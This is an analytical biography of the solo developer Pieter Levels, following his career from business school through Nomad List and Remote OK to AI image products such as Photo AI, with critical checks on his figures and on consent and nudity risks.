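# Pieter Levels: a career from business school to one-person AI products

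## Business studies, a music channel and the 12-startup challenge

Pieter Levels, who posts online as @levelsio, is a Dutch programmer and entrepreneur who designs, builds and runs internet products, mostly alone. The best known are Nomad List, a ranking of cities for remote workers, the job board Remote OK, and Photo AI, which generates photographs of its users. He says he has no funding, employees or office. People who want to start small software businesses study his career because one person has done work that usually takes a company, and because much of the record is public. He publishes income figures and a list of his projects, most of which he says never succeeded or made money. For the early years, though, nearly every number comes from Levels himself, and some have changed between tellings.

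Levels calls himself an indie maker, someone who designs, codes, launches and runs their own internet products, alone or nearly so. Indie makers usually bootstrap, building a business from its own income without outside investors. They tend to begin with a minimum viable product (MVP), the simplest version that can test whether people want the product. Levels was also a digital nomad for years, working over the internet while moving between cities or countries. Other digital nomads became the audience for his first lasting product.

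### Two theses

Levels studied international business administration at three universities from 2006 to 2012. In 2009 he went to Seoul on an exchange, his first time outside Europe, and he credits it with everything that came after. Having already lived in Asia was at least part of the reason he chose to go there when he left the Netherlands four years later.

For his bachelor's thesis, *Firm Size & Innovation*, finished at VU University Amsterdam in September 2010, Levels examined whether small firms innovate better than large ones (Levels, 2010). He found three positions in the literature. The first, going back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, was that innovation rises with firm size because a large firm can pay for many ideas and profit from the few that work. The second was that small firms do better because they adapt faster, and the third was that size and innovation are unrelated.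 Levels took no side. He drew ten hypotheses from the literature and put them to three people: the head of a four-person unit in an industrial design firm, an IT strategy consultant at an oil and gas multinational, and the founder of a website through which independent musicians sold their own CDs.

Their answers led him to accept seven hypotheses and reject three. Large firms had more money and a wider spread of projects, so they could absorb failures. Small firms had less bureaucracy, reacted faster and cooperated more with outsiders, and their owners often ran them and could look beyond short-term profit. He rejected the ideas that large firms innovate more cheaply, that only they can make innovation a formal task, and that radical products come mainly from small firms. His conclusion contradicts the last rejection by crediting small firms with more radical innovation. Overall, he concluded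 that the better size depends on the industry, and that a large firm can copy many of a small one's strengths by splitting into independent units.

Levels acknowledged that three interviews were limited evidence, and his categories were loose. He counted the design firm, with around 100 staff and €10 million in revenue, as small, and the music company, with 85 staff and $12 million, as large. The thesis's point about risk matters more for his later career. It holds that a small firm stakes its future on one or a few projects, while a large firm can make many bets and needs only some of them to succeed. The music founder offered an exception, arguing that innovation does not always cost money. Whether or not Levels had this in mind in 2014, the 12-startup challenge applied the large firm's approach to a one-person business, which was feasible only because each startup cost so little.

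Levels's September 2012 master's thesis at the Rotterdam School of Management was about how technology had changed the music industry. He was making music himself, and *My 2012 master's thesis on how technology changed the music industry* (Levels, 2012) describes this as the subject he most wanted to understand. Major record labels had controlled the production and distribution of music for almost a century. *How technology changed the music industry* (Levels, 2012) likens them to venture capitalists because they backed many artists so that a few successes could pay for the rest. Cheap software then replaced much of the studio, and the internet replaced much of the record shop. Levels interviewed 12 people (artists, agents, and people from labels and platforms) about how these changes had affected musicians.

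More people could now make and release music, so artists faced more competition and less loyal listeners. Record sales no longer looked like a viable long-term source of income. Live shows brought in most of the money, and streaming on services such as YouTube and Spotify seemed the most promising of the new models, provided the payouts kept rising. Artists no longer needed a label, but Levels advised most of them against complete independence. He recommended handing other work to outside agencies so that it wouldn't take time away from the music.

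Levels had once written a case against doing everything alone, but he later became known for working that way and gave founders nearly the opposite advice. In a January 2018 talk in Bali, he told the audience to learn coding and design themselves and to do without a co-founder. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because marketing distracts a musician in a way that coding does not distract a software founder.

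### Panda Mix Show and the move to Asia

By the time of his master's thesis, Levels was living on the kind of platform income he thought promising. As a student he had started a YouTube channel to promote his own music. It became Panda Mix Show, a series of dubstep, drum and bass, techno and house mixes, and YouTube paid him a share of the advertising money. The podcast Hack the Entrepreneur, which interviewed him in September 2014, put the channel at over 100 million views. The channel was earning $2,000 a month by the time he graduated in 2012, according to *The Birth of Nomad List* (Razavi, 2022), a chapter from a book on digital nomads. Levels himself has said $2,000 to $3,000.

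In *Reset your life*, written within days of landing in Bangkok, Levels (2013) traced his decision to leave the Netherlands to a panic attack late in 2012. He thought six cups of coffee a day had triggered it, but that the underlying cause was a comfortable life in which nothing changed any more. In later accounts he added that his friends had taken office jobs, which he did not want to do, and that a friend had suggested running the music channel from a laptop while travelling. It took him about four months to give up his Amsterdam apartment and sell his possessions. He used the roughly $3,000 from the sale to buy a MacBook and flew to Thailand in mid-April 2013. He had also sold his camera and musical equipment, which ended the YouTube projects he ran with a friend.

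For a while the plan worked. In October 2013, Levels reported in *What I learnt from bootstrapping my startup from Thailand in six months* that he had automated most of his work on Panda Mix Show and hired two employees to do the rest. His rule about having no staff therefore came later. He had also built a YouTube analytics startup that had its first users. He was spending about $1,400 a month.

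Levels recalled in the 2018 talk that the channel's monthly income then fell to $900, $700, $500 and eventually $200. At $500, it would have covered roughly a third of his spending in Thailand. The October post describes a growing business, so most of the fall probably came soon after it. He went back to his parents' house for the winter, anxious and depressed. His father's remedy for depression was to order a heap of sand and shovel it from one place to another, and Levels decided to do the same with software.

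### The rules of the challenge

Levels planned to launch 12 startups in 12 months, a plan he dates to 1 March 2014. He took the idea from Jennifer Dewalt, who had made 180 websites in 180 days while learning web development from scratch. Levels could already build websites, but he wanted a fixed number and a deadline to help him solve two other problems, which he thought most creative people shared.

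The 12-startup challenge was meant to address two problems, finishing products and launching them. Perfectionists always find another feature to add, and as a project nears completion, the next idea starts to look more attractive. People also imagine a perfect launch with major press coverage and a rush of users, suspect that reality will disappoint them, and so launch half-heartedly or not at all. Levels had seen startups that were still a single page collecting email addresses after a year. He gave himself one month per product to choose the idea, build it and take it to the press, and he announced the plan publicly so that other people could check whether he kept to it. Years later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Pieter Levels*, he said the hard part of such a month was deciding what to leave out.

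At the end of the month, Levels would count a product as a failure if it showed no sign of being "somewhat in demand". This test was forgiving because it did not require revenue, and the first product had no payment button. He has since become much stricter. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he treated an idea as validated only when people took out their credit cards.

Levels expected complaints about the word "startup", so he defined it. He drew on Eric Ries, who says a startup delivers something new under extreme uncertainty, and the investor Paul Graham, who says the only essential thing is growth. He combined their definitions into "A startup delivers a new product and grows it fast". He argued that big companies had also begun with small products, and that a beginner learns more from putting something small on the market than from waiting for a grand vision. His argument for starting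 small is good, but "product launches" would have been a more accurate, if less catchy, name for the projects, since few of them grew fast. By September 2014 he was conceding to Hack the Entrepreneur that they were not strictly startups, because a viable business takes years to build.

### Eight launches

Levels lists eight products under the challenge and gives the last two the same number, 7. The dates below come from his list of projects. Product Hunt is a site where users vote on new products, and Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers.

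| Launch | Product | What it did | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2014 | Play My Inbox | Made a playlist from music links in a user's email | Over 2,000 users in a month, no income |
| 20 April 2014 | Go Fucking Do It | Charged people who missed a goal they had set | Over $30,000 pledged, few charges |
| 31 May 2014 | Tubelytics | Showed live YouTube statistics to publishers | Some large media brands as users |
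| 29 July 2014 | Nomad List | Ranked cities for remote workers | First on Product Hunt and Hacker News |
| 31 August 2014 | Nomad Jobs | Listed jobs at fully remote companies | Quiet launch, slow coverage |
| 3 October 2014 | GIFbook | Printed animated GIFs as flip books | Margin of 2–3% |
| 30 October 2014 | #nomads | Hosted a chat community for remote workers | Over 2,000 members |
| 22 February 2015 | Remote OK | Gathered remote jobs from other job boards | First on Product Hunt |

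Play My Inbox mostly taught Levels about publicity. In *Over 2,000 people played their inbox with Play My Inbox*, Levels (2014) reports that he pitched it to five technology and music blogs and that two wrote about it. The keenest users were music journalists, who receive many tracks by email, while other people balked at giving a stranger's website access to their inbox. Levels later recalled "tens of thousands" of users, but the figure of 2,000 is safer because he wrote it down a month after the launch.

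Go Fucking Do It was the first to bring in money. A user entered a goal, a deadline, a sum and a credit card number, and named a friend as supervisor. When the deadline came, the site emailed the friend to ask whether the user had succeeded. If the friend answered no, the site charged the card and Levels kept the money. Levels (2014), in *How Go Fucking Do It raised $30,000+ in pledges*, counted almost 30,000 visitors in the first weeks. About 1% of them set a goal, for $78.54 on average, and he put the share of those he could actually charge at 1%. To earn about $2,000 a month he would therefore need 250,000 monthly visitors:

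250,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × $78.54 ≈ $1,964

By the same calculation, 30,000 visitors bring in about $236, far less than the $30,000 in the title. One reason was that supervisors never reported a result for 55% of the goals, probably because they had not read the email. Levels still turned down a $45,000 offer for the site. In 2018 he recalled that it had added $500 a month to his income, so either it earned more after those first weeks or he remembered the amount as larger than it was.

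Tubelytics, another of the 12 projects, looks very much like the YouTube analytics startup Levels had already built in Thailand in 2013. If they are the same, it was not one month's work. GIFbook had customers but made hardly any profit, and Levels later guessed that he had lost money on it after tax. It relied on an outside printer whose books held exactly 50 frames, so he wrote code to stretch or repeat each animation to fit.

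In October, Levels (2014) admitted in *GIFbook, the first animated GIF flipbook* that he was behind on his monthly schedule because the response to Nomad List had been overwhelming. After #nomads, he launched nothing for almost four months. By then the challenge itself was drawing attention. The Next Web, Tech in Asia and Wired wrote about it, and Levels thought Wired had covered it well (*How I built Remote*). Thousands of people emailed him or followed him on Twitter. Other developers took up the format, including Walker, who cheerfully admitted to stealing it in *I'm Shipping 12 Startups in 12 Months*.

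Levels launched eight startups for the challenge, and he links no later launch to it on his list of projects, which he last updated in September 2022. An often-repeated version says that he launched 12 and that two succeeded. *Everything from levels.io*, eChai Ventures' reading list for founders, repeats those numbers and recommends planning around that ratio. It also says the launches met mostly silence until two became real businesses, but even the first two launches received press coverage. Razavi calls Nomad List the seventh startup, but it was the fourth, according to both Levels's own posts and Indie Hackers' *Growing a Community for Digital Nomads to $33,000/mo*.

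Two of the eight products, Nomad List and Remote OK, became lasting businesses. #nomads became part of Nomad List, and Nomad Jobs merged with Remote OK, so four of the eight ended up in those two businesses. Neither fraction is a good guide to someone else's chances, because the launches were not independent. In a 2018 talk, Levels compared his method to firing a shotgun and seeing what sticks, which fits the first four products, since they had little in common. But he also said in that talk that he had built Remote OK on the success of Nomad List, and of the four products he launched after Nomad List, all but GIFbook were for remote workers.

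## Nomad List, Remote OK and the book MAKE

### From a spreadsheet to a membership site

Nomad List began as a Google spreadsheet. Levels recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that in 2014 he had about $500 a month and needed cities where he could rent a room for around $200 and get internet fast enough to work. Connections in much of Asia and South America ran at about 0.5 megabits per second, too slow for a YouTube video. He listed internet speeds, living costs and other facts in the spreadsheet, let anyone edit it and posted the link on Twitter. He had a few thousand followers and got five retweets, which was enough for strangers to start adding data.

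Levels's accounts of how the site began differ. On the podcast, he said he had the idea in Chiang Mai, Thailand. *How did Nomads.com get started?*, his history of the site under its present name, places him in Bali. He also remembered hundreds of cities in the spreadsheet, but in *Nomad List 2.0*, posted as levelsio in 2015, he said he had started with 25 cities and 100 data points, or four facts per city.

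Two days after Nomad List launched in July 2014, The Next Web (2014) described it as a list that ranked cities by visitors' votes and showed each city's temperature, internet speed and estimated cost of living. A year later, the site had over 500 cities and 50,000 data points. In July 2019, Levels reported in *Nomad List turns 5* that it had over a million data points, on subjects from climate to gender equality.

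Some of the volunteers' data was wrong. Many users from India gave Indian cities the best score for everything, and Levels noticed that ratings differed according to where the raters came from. More votes would not have fixed this, because they tend to cancel out random errors but not a bias that many voters share. Levels began replacing the scores with public data from the World Bank and the United Nations.

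Public data was also limited because most of these datasets cover whole countries. Bangkok and Chiang Mai get the same score for freedom of speech, and a single safety figure for Brazil does not show how widely safety varies between places. When Fridman looked up Austin during the interview, the site rated it unsafe for women, and Levels could not explain why.

The other replacement was members' own travel, which they log on their profiles. By 2024, about half of the ranking was based on where they actually were. Faking a trip takes more effort than giving a high score. But popularity is an imperfect guide to whether a city suits someone, and it can reinforce itself, because a high ranking draws people to a city and their trips then raise its ranking.

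Levels made his money from the community around the data. Levels (2017) explains in *Nomad List Founder*, a page he later updated, that paid membership began with the group chat on Slack, a messaging service. He then added trip logs, a climate search and dating. In a January 2022 interview, *Money, happiness and productivity as a solo founder (Indiehackers Podcast)*, he put the price of lifetime membership at $80 to $100 and the number of new members at about 500 a month, which comes to $40,000 to $50,000 a month. Since members pay only once, the site depends on a steady supply of new ones. Levels thought newcomers also kept the chat from going stale, and he expected it to start dying if he raised the price until only 100 people joined each month.

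The site may be attracting fewer newcomers. By April 2026 it had received 151.7 million visits, an average of just over a million a month since launch, but it was then receiving about 432,000 a month.

### Remote OK: from collecting jobs to selling posts

A month after launching Nomad List, Levels opened a job board called Nomad Jobs, which used the same logo and drew on the same audience. Employers submitted vacancies by email, and Levels charged them $50 extra to highlight one in yellow. He soon realised that at least 90% of remote jobs went to people who were not nomads, such as parents who wanted to work from home, and that these people needed their own site.

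The first version of Remote OK, in February 2015, listed only jobs collected from ordinary job boards, which had plenty of remote jobs but no proper category for them. Levels wrote a separate script for each board in PHP, a web programming language. Each script went through the board's feed, picked out the remote jobs, converted them to a common format and stored them in SQLite, a simple database. Getting this right took weeks. Some boards listed the company and position separately, while others ran them together in a sentence, and a search for "remote" also found advertisements stating that the job was not remote. Levels also collected remote jobs that some boards had listed under Remote, Oregon, a real place.

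Anyone who clicked on a job on Remote OK went to the board it had come from. In 2015 Levels thought it would be unethical to charge employers for posting on the site, because he would be taking other boards' listings and then competing with them. He planned to sell sponsorship of a jobs email instead. He expected 10,000 subscribers to bring in $3,000 to $7,500 a month at $10 to $25 per thousand emails, which assumes that every subscriber gets an email every day. He had 3,723 subscribers, and a month after launch he was still building the program to send the emails.

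The boards liked the traffic, and several made special feeds for him. But Remote OK earned nothing in its first year, as far as Levels remembers, and he dropped his objection to charging employers. After the merger with Nomad Jobs, he sold posts directly, at first for $1 each. Employers now pay before Remote OK publishes a post and can save up to 50% by buying several together. By late 2021, some large companies were paying around $20,000 for a bundle.

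Levels had expected remote work to become mainstream in about 2035. It happened in 2020, during the pandemic, and Remote OK's income rose sharply. He said he hadn't done much to cause this and found it strange to profit from a disaster that had killed millions. He may have been a little too modest, since income jumped again around March or April 2021, after he began requiring employers to state a salary. Companies complained by email, but a new Colorado law on salaries in job advertisements strengthened his position, and he thought the salary requirement had brought in more job seekers.

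### What the two sites earned

Most of the figures below come from the January 2022 interview, in which the host read several of them from Remote OK's public revenue chart. The 2019 figure for Nomad List comes from Levels's page about the site. Holloway, the publisher of Razavi's book, reports Nomad List's revenue and a 93% profit margin for February 2022.

| Date | Nomad List, per year | Remote OK, per year |
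|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | no figure | $30,000 |
| End of 2017 | no figure | $82,000 |
| During 2018 | $180,000 ($15,000 a month) | $60,000 ($5,000 a month) |
| End of 2018 | no figure | about $200,000 |
| 2019 | about $300,000 | almost $300,000 |
| Late 2021 to February 2022 | $679,000 | $1.4 million |

The two rows for 2018 are hard to reconcile. The monthly amounts are Levels's recollection, so the chart is more reliable. He also remembered earning about $500,000 a year in 2016 and 2017, when he was annoyed that growth had stalled. Remote OK's figures make that unlikely, and the amount fits 2019 much better. The latest figures are more consistent. The two sites together come to about $2.1 million, and Levels said in the interview that he was making 2 million a year.

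Between the end of 2019 and late 2021, Remote OK's income grew almost fivefold and Nomad List's roughly doubled, leaving Remote OK as Levels's highest-earning product. The pandemic closed borders, which hurt nomads, but it also led far more people to look for jobs they could do from home.

### How one person runs them

Levels builds his sites with PHP, SQLite and jQuery, an old library of code for interactive web pages. He has said this was an accident. He knew these tools when his products became popular, put "learn Node.js" (a newer alternative) on his to-do list, and never found the time. Other programmers tease him about it, but he has not had to rebuild working sites each time newer tools came into fashion.

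Much of the routine work runs on cron, a standard program that starts scripts at set times. Levels writes a script, sets it to run every hour, for example, and leaves it alone. To find out when something breaks, he makes "health check" pages that run tests on the database, such as whether the internet speed for Amsterdam is plausible or whether anyone has signed up in the past 24 hours. The page shows a green tick for each test that passes and a red cross for each that fails. An outside service, Uptime Robot, checks the page every minute, and Levels gets a message on his phone if it finds a red cross.

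He also publishes changes straight to the live site, without testing them on a private copy first. A change takes one or two seconds to go live, and he counted about 37,000 in a year, or roughly 100 a day. He called the practice idiotic for any big company. It suits him because he gets the alerts for his own mistakes and can fix them within minutes.

Levels automated Nomad List's meetups instead of hiring someone to organise them. He built a page where a member picks a city and a date and can see how many other members will be there. The site then announces the meetup on Twitter and messages everyone in the city. In 2024 members were holding about 30 meetups a month without his help.

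Moderation was harder to automate, because a script with fixed rules can't distinguish a joke from an insult. For years Nomad List had human moderators, and members accused them of bias. By 2024 Levels had replaced them with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which checked anonymous city reviews for racism and other abuse and monitored a chat with 10,000 members. Levels found it very accurate, including with humour, but gave no error rate.

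### How alone is alone?

In August 2026 Levels still said he worked alone, without employees. Nothing in the record contradicts this for the programming of Nomad List and Remote OK. He told Fridman that he had never written code with another person for any length of time. One developer lasted only a week because he wanted to replace all the jQuery with a newer framework.

Other people have also worked on the products. In the 2022 interview, Levels said he had "some contractors, but they don't really develop". One was a Filipino woman who handled customer support from Vietnam and later Morocco. He had trouble paying her because her nationality, her location, his nationality, his home and his company involved five countries. He also used human moderators, and later hired an AI developer for ten months to work on Photo AI.

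People Levels doesn't pay also do some of the work. Volunteers supplied Nomad List's first data, and members run its meetups. Rebase, a service he launched in 2021 for people moving to Portugal, refers customers to lawyers for a commission, and it brought in so many customers that the lawyers hired five more people. "No employees" is accurate for the products he runs now, and "alone" is fair if it means that he does the design and coding and makes the decisions. But someone who copies the model should expect to pay for support at some point, and to need users who will do some of the work for free.

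### The method in MAKE

Levels set out his way of working in *MAKE: Bootstrapper's Handbook*, which he wrote in public and self-published. He dates its release to 12 March 2018, seven weeks after the talk in Bali that he considers a summary of it. By March 2021 the book had sold over 10,000 copies, which he marked with a gold digital edition priced from 1 ether (a cryptocurrency). By August 2026 it had sold over 30,000. Sales averaged roughly 300 a month both before and after March 2021.

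The book has seven steps: idea, build, launch, grow, monetise, automate and exit. Levels went through them with Fridman in 2024.

To find ideas, he recommends listing everything that annoys you in daily life and choosing a problem you can solve. Travel helps because it is uncomfortable and you see products that don't exist at home yet. He thinks starting with a new technology and looking for a use is riskier, though he admitted he was doing this himself with AI now that he could afford to.

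Levels advises building with whatever you already know. A spreadsheet is enough, as Nomad List showed, and you can rewrite the code later. At launch, he advises going where people with the problem already gather, such as a Reddit forum, and offering them a solution without sounding like an advertiser. He also gives each product its own name and web address. Rebase could have been a page on Nomad List, but people pay more attention to a new business than to a new page, and he can merge the two later.

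Levels argued that growth should come from posts and short videos, since a beginner can't afford advertising. He also said follower counts matter less than they used to, because platforms show a post to a few hundred people and spread it further if those people like it. That may be true, but he already had a large audience when he said it.

Levels advises charging from the start. In his experience, free users rarely become paying ones and are more likely to abuse the service. Netflix can charge $10 a month because it has so many customers, but he thinks someone working alone needs to charge at least $30. A thousand customers at that price would bring in $30,000 a month.

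Neither of his first two big sites began this way. Nomad List's income came from a community he added after launch, and Remote OK made no money for a year. If he had followed the rule and dropped both because nobody was paying in the first month, he would have lost the products that made his name. The rule does protect people from spending years on something nobody will buy, which is probably the more common mistake.

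Automation comes before hiring, for the reasons his own sites illustrate. Levels told Fridman not to ask him about the last step, exit, because he had never sold a company. Buyers typically offer three to five times a year's revenue or profit. At three times profit, he could instead keep the site for three years, earn the same amount and still own it. He would want six to eight times. He complained that buyers spend six to twelve months inspecting a company and then lower the price, when the seller is too invested to walk away. His calculation is correct only if profits hold up for those three years. Remote OK's did far better than that, but the fall in Nomads.com's traffic is a reason not to count on steady profits.

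### Hoodmaps, which people loved and nobody paid for

Levels followed the early steps almost exactly with Hoodmaps (2017). He had noticed that visitors to Amsterdam got stuck in the tourist centre and missed the areas he liked. He built a map on which anyone could colour parts of a city by type, with red for tourists, green for rich people and yellow for hipsters. He livestreamed the work and had a working version within days.

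The site divides each city into small squares by rounding the coordinates, and a scheduled script gives each square the colour that most people chose. Users immediately drew penises, but these did little harm because the vandals drew in different places and honest users outvoted them. Voting had failed on Nomad List because its biased users all skewed the results in the same direction.

Hoodmaps reached the front page of Reddit and had about 5,000 visitors at once. It used up its Google Maps allowance and the map stopped loading, so Levels moved to Mapbox. When the site went viral again around 2023, Mapbox billed him $20,000 but later agreed to take less. He has since switched to an open-source map.

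Levels tried several ways to make money from Hoodmaps, and none worked. A map fills about 90% of the screen, which leaves little room for advertising. He thought charging for access would drive away 99% of the users, including the people who supply the data. Popularity made things worse, since every visitor added to the map bill. He cheerfully keeps the site running at a loss, which Nomad List pays for, and uses its maps on Nomad List's city pages. This fits a line Razavi quotes from MAKE, in which Levels says he is more interested in having a positive influence on people's lives than in extra revenue.

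### One success or a method?

A sceptic could say that MAKE turns one unusual success into general advice. In the 2022 interview, Levels recalled similar criticism from people who told him that he had made one successful project eight years earlier and should go away. He was pleased that he could answer them with Rebase, which was bringing in $30,000 to $50,000 a month.

By Levels's count, four of his more than 70 projects had made money and grown. But Remote OK began as an offshoot of Nomad List, and Rebase served the same nomads once they wanted to settle down. The pandemic helped both Remote OK and Rebase. Nomad List is the only one of the three that he launched without an established audience of nomads, so it is the most relevant case for a beginner.

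Levels includes his failures in his project list, and he estimated that perhaps 40 or 50% of success comes from luck and background. He also said that his way wasn't the only one, citing Stewart Butterfield, who co-founded Flickr and Slack after far fewer attempts. He defends making many products by arguing that each one improves your skills and contacts, which raises the odds that later ones succeed.

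His own record gives a rough idea of those odds. If every launch had a 4 in 70 chance, independent of the others, then the chance of at least one success in 12 launches would be:

1 − (66/70)¹² ≈ 0.51

That is about even, and probably generous to a beginner, because the 4 in 70 includes products that Levels launched when he was already well known. The method therefore depends on being able to keep going through many failures. Levels made many of his early projects at university, where the Dutch government gave him about $250 a month and lectures left him plenty of free time. He had given up on music after about five years, then watched people who had started alongside him become famous DJs after ten, so he decided to give startups at least a decade.

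## Interior AI, Avatar AI and Photo AI

### Starting with the technology

Levels launched IdeasAI, his first product built with a large AI model, on 6 September 2020. It used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to generate ideas for new businesses. Levels lists no other AI product until This House Does Not Exist, exactly two years later. By then Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model that anyone could download and adapt, had come out.

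Levels found Stable Diffusion on Twitter and installed a version that another programmer had adapted for MacBooks. With no particular problem in mind, he tried different subjects to see what the model was good at, and found that it drew people badly but houses well. So he made a site that generated pictures of modern houses, added a description to each and let visitors vote for their favourites. The site was popular until people got bored. Levels got bored too, because the houses all started to look the same.

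Levels started from a technology, which he considers riskier than starting from a problem. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a solution in search of a problem usually fails. This House Does Not Exist had that weakness, since people enjoyed its pictures but had no obvious use for them. But the model also generated good interiors, and many people have a room they want to redecorate.

### From a room to a face

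Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on captioned images from the internet. They mixed random noise into each image and trained the model to predict the noise, with the caption as a clue. In simplified form, the mixture is:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The image is untouched when a is 1 and only noise is left when a is 0. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and a written prompt. The model estimates which part is noise and the program removes a little of it, repeating for perhaps 20 to 50 steps until a clear picture remains. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which is one reason it could run on a laptop.

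Image-to-image generation starts partway through the denoising process. The program takes a user's photo of a room and adds only some noise. For example, it might combine 0.5 times the photo with about 0.87 times the noise. The model then removes the noise, guided by a new prompt. Large shapes such as walls and windows tend to survive, while textures and small objects change. The more noise the program adds, the more of the room the model can change.

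Levels used this for Interior AI. He uploaded a photo of his own home, asked for a maximalist design and got back an image of the room in that style. Within a week of launch, he recalled, the site was making $10,000 to $20,000 a month, and in 2024 it was making $40,000 to $50,000. Interior AI had a practical use that the house site lacked. He later reused most of its code for Photo AI.

Levels wanted better interiors, so he learned fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. He collected pictures of beautiful rooms and trained a version that specialised in them. Then, for fun, he did the same with photos of himself, and to his surprise it worked.

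The method for training a model on one person is called DreamBooth. It pairs each photo of the person with a caption containing a rare word, such as "a photo of a zxq man", and trains the model to recover the photos from noise when given those captions. It can also mix in pictures of other men, so that the model doesn't start giving every man the same face. Afterwards, when given the prompt "zxq man as a medieval warrior", the model combines the new face with what it learned about medieval warriors in its original training.

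The model has no independent way to tell which part of the photos the new word refers to. If the person wears a green shirt in all of them, the shirt fits the word as well as the face does, and green shirts will turn up in the results. The face should therefore be the only thing that stays the same. In *What type of photos should I upload for creating an AI model?*, @levelsio asks customers for different places, angles, clothes and expressions, and tells them to leave out hats, sunglasses and other people.

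Even good photos need some preparation. Levels first cropped customers' full-body photos to the face, which made it clearer what the model should learn. But the crops didn't show whether a customer was thin or muscular, so he began mixing them with full-body photos.

### Avatar AI, launched without any code behind it

On 26 October 2022, Levels posted pictures from a model he had trained on his own face. He had chosen them carefully, because about 99% of the results were bad. People messaged him asking for pictures of themselves or their girlfriends.

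Levels didn't have time to build an app, so he put up a single web page with a link to Stripe, the payment service. After paying, customers entered their email address and uploaded their photos through an online form. He had no code to process the orders, so for the first few hundred customers he downloaded and unzipped the photos himself, trained a model, generated pictures from a text file of prompts and emailed the results from his personal address. He thinks, but isn't sure, that about 1,000 people paid in the first 24 hours. The manual work quickly became too much, so he wrote code to automate it.

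The launch followed his rule of charging from the start more closely than Nomad List or Remote OK had. People paid before a working website existed, so he knew the automation was worth building. This approach depended on customers being willing to wait for a stranger to email them pictures of themselves.

Levels reported $100,000 in sales in a post, and told Fridman in 2024 that Avatar AI had made about $150,000 in a week. At $30 per customer, those amounts would be about 3,300 and 5,000 orders. In the same interview he mentioned $10,000 a day, or only $70,000 a week. The figures may cover different periods, but the $100,000 is probably the safest to use because he posted it closer to the time.

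### A supplier raises its price

Levels rented the computing power for training from an outside platform, which charged him $3 per customer. He was posting his sales on Twitter, and he believes the platform saw them and raised its price to $20 for that reason. His margin on each customer, before other costs, changed as follows:

- at the old price, $30 − $3 = $27
- at the new price, $30 − $20 = $10

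Levels said his profit was gone, which exaggerates a little, but he had lost $17 per order. He asked the company to go back to $3 and got a vague answer. Fridman suggested that he could have complained to his large audience, but Levels thought it would be dirty to turn people against a company. He wanted to switch to another provider, but there were no others at the time.

So he messaged the head of Replicate, a platform that ran other AI models, and asked for DreamBooth. Replicate refused because each training run took half an hour and it didn't have enough graphics processors. Levels kept asking, and a week later Replicate agreed to offer it. By 2024 he had used the platform to train models of about 36,000 people. The service he had asked for also made it easier for other developers to compete with him, and many of them built avatar apps.

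### Lensa

Lensa, a photo-editing app that had been around since 2018, overtook him. It added "magic avatars" in late 2022, also using Stable Diffusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported 1.6 million downloads in November, 631% more than in October. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Misogynistic data sets and Magic Avatars* (2022), the feature attracted 5.8 million users in its first week and Lensa's owner made $8.2 million in five days, more than 50 times what Levels remembered making in a week.

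Levels's explanation was that Lensa's developers were better at phone apps and already had users they could notify. Price must have mattered too. Lensa charged about $4 for 50 pictures, and Rickard (2022), in *Lessons from Lensa*, estimated that training a model and generating the pictures on Amazon's cloud service cost about $0.30. If that is roughly right, Levels had been paying ten times as much even before the price increase. If he had charged $4, he would have made $1 per customer before the increase and lost $16 after it.

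Levels said Lensa quickly built an app that did the same thing as his. But Product Hunt found it hard to say who had been first. Another avatar service, Astria, had appeared there in late October, before Avatar AI.

Levels said he was a little sad about Lensa because he had never had such fierce competition, but he thought its developers had done a great job. He had already decided that the avatars were kitsch and that the craze would soon pass. He wanted to make realistic photos, which was much harder because a slightly wrong face that people accept as part of the style in a painting looks like a mistake in a photo.

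### Photo AI

*Photo AI by Pieter Levels*, a case study by an Indie Hackers user, dates Photo AI's launch to 10 February 2023. Customers train a model on their own photos and describe the picture they want. Unlike Avatar AI, Photo AI is a subscription. In June 2023, PetaPixel's *The ‘World’s First AI Photographer’ Undercuts Real Photographers* listed plans from $29 a month for 1,000 photos to $299 for 25,000.

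The early results were poor, but people still signed up. The landing page listed monthly revenue of $28,672 in April 2023, and a few months later the photography magazine Inside Imaging cited $64,000 from Levels's Twitter profile. PPC Land later reported $132,000, also from his profile. The press coverage therefore doesn't independently confirm the income.

Levels improved the pictures by experimenting on his customers. He didn't understand some of the settings, such as the number of steps and the method for removing noise, and comparing results himself was slow. Photo AI was generating over a million photos a month, so he gave about 10% of users random settings and recorded which photos they downloaded or marked as favourites. When a setting did better by a statistically significant margin, he switched everyone to it. He told people about the tests when they signed up.

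He called this the breakthrough, and stopped doing much of it once the gains became small. It's a good method for someone without a research team, but it measures which pictures people like, and those may not be the most accurate ones. Levels said that customers often rejected accurate pictures because they had a wrong idea of their own faces, so a system that learns from their favourites could easily learn to make flattering pictures.

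At the time of the 2024 interview, he was still using Stable Diffusion 1.5. He thought the newer versions were worse for pictures of people, partly because of their added safety features. He said about half of the photos looked like the customer, and complained that AI startups pretend their products are perfect.

### Nudity, consent and photographers

Levels said that Stable Diffusion by itself mangled faces, and that the first versions to produce believable bodies were ones people had fine-tuned on pornography. The popular photorealistic models were still based on that material, so he had to add instructions against nudity to the prompts. Google Vision, an image-recognition service, also checked every photo before the customer saw it. By his account, it missed a nipple at least once, and a journalist complained. He said he used the filter because journalists get angry, but a better reason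 is that customers who ask for a portrait haven't agreed to a nude.

Models that weren't fine-tuned on pornography had this problem too. Lensa gave a reporter for MIT Technology Review explicit pictures of herself, according to the privacy association IAPP's *Popular AI avatar creator can produce nonconsensual explicit images of users* (2022). A researcher quoted there pointed to the large amount of sexualised material on the internet, the source of Stable Diffusion's training images. *Avatars Gone Wild*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that users could manipulate Lensa into making more explicit pictures, perhaps of someone else.

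Photo AI's *Terms of Use* (2024) ban nudes, pornography and pictures of minors, and require explicit consent from anyone whose face a customer uses. But customers can still upload another person's photos without consent. Levels had trained a model on 10 or 20 pictures of Fridman from Google Images to demonstrate the product to him. Fridman was happy to see the results, but a stranger could have collected the same pictures. In 2023, Inside Imaging's reporter emailed the legal address in the site's terms and the message bounced, so it would have been difficult to complain privately.

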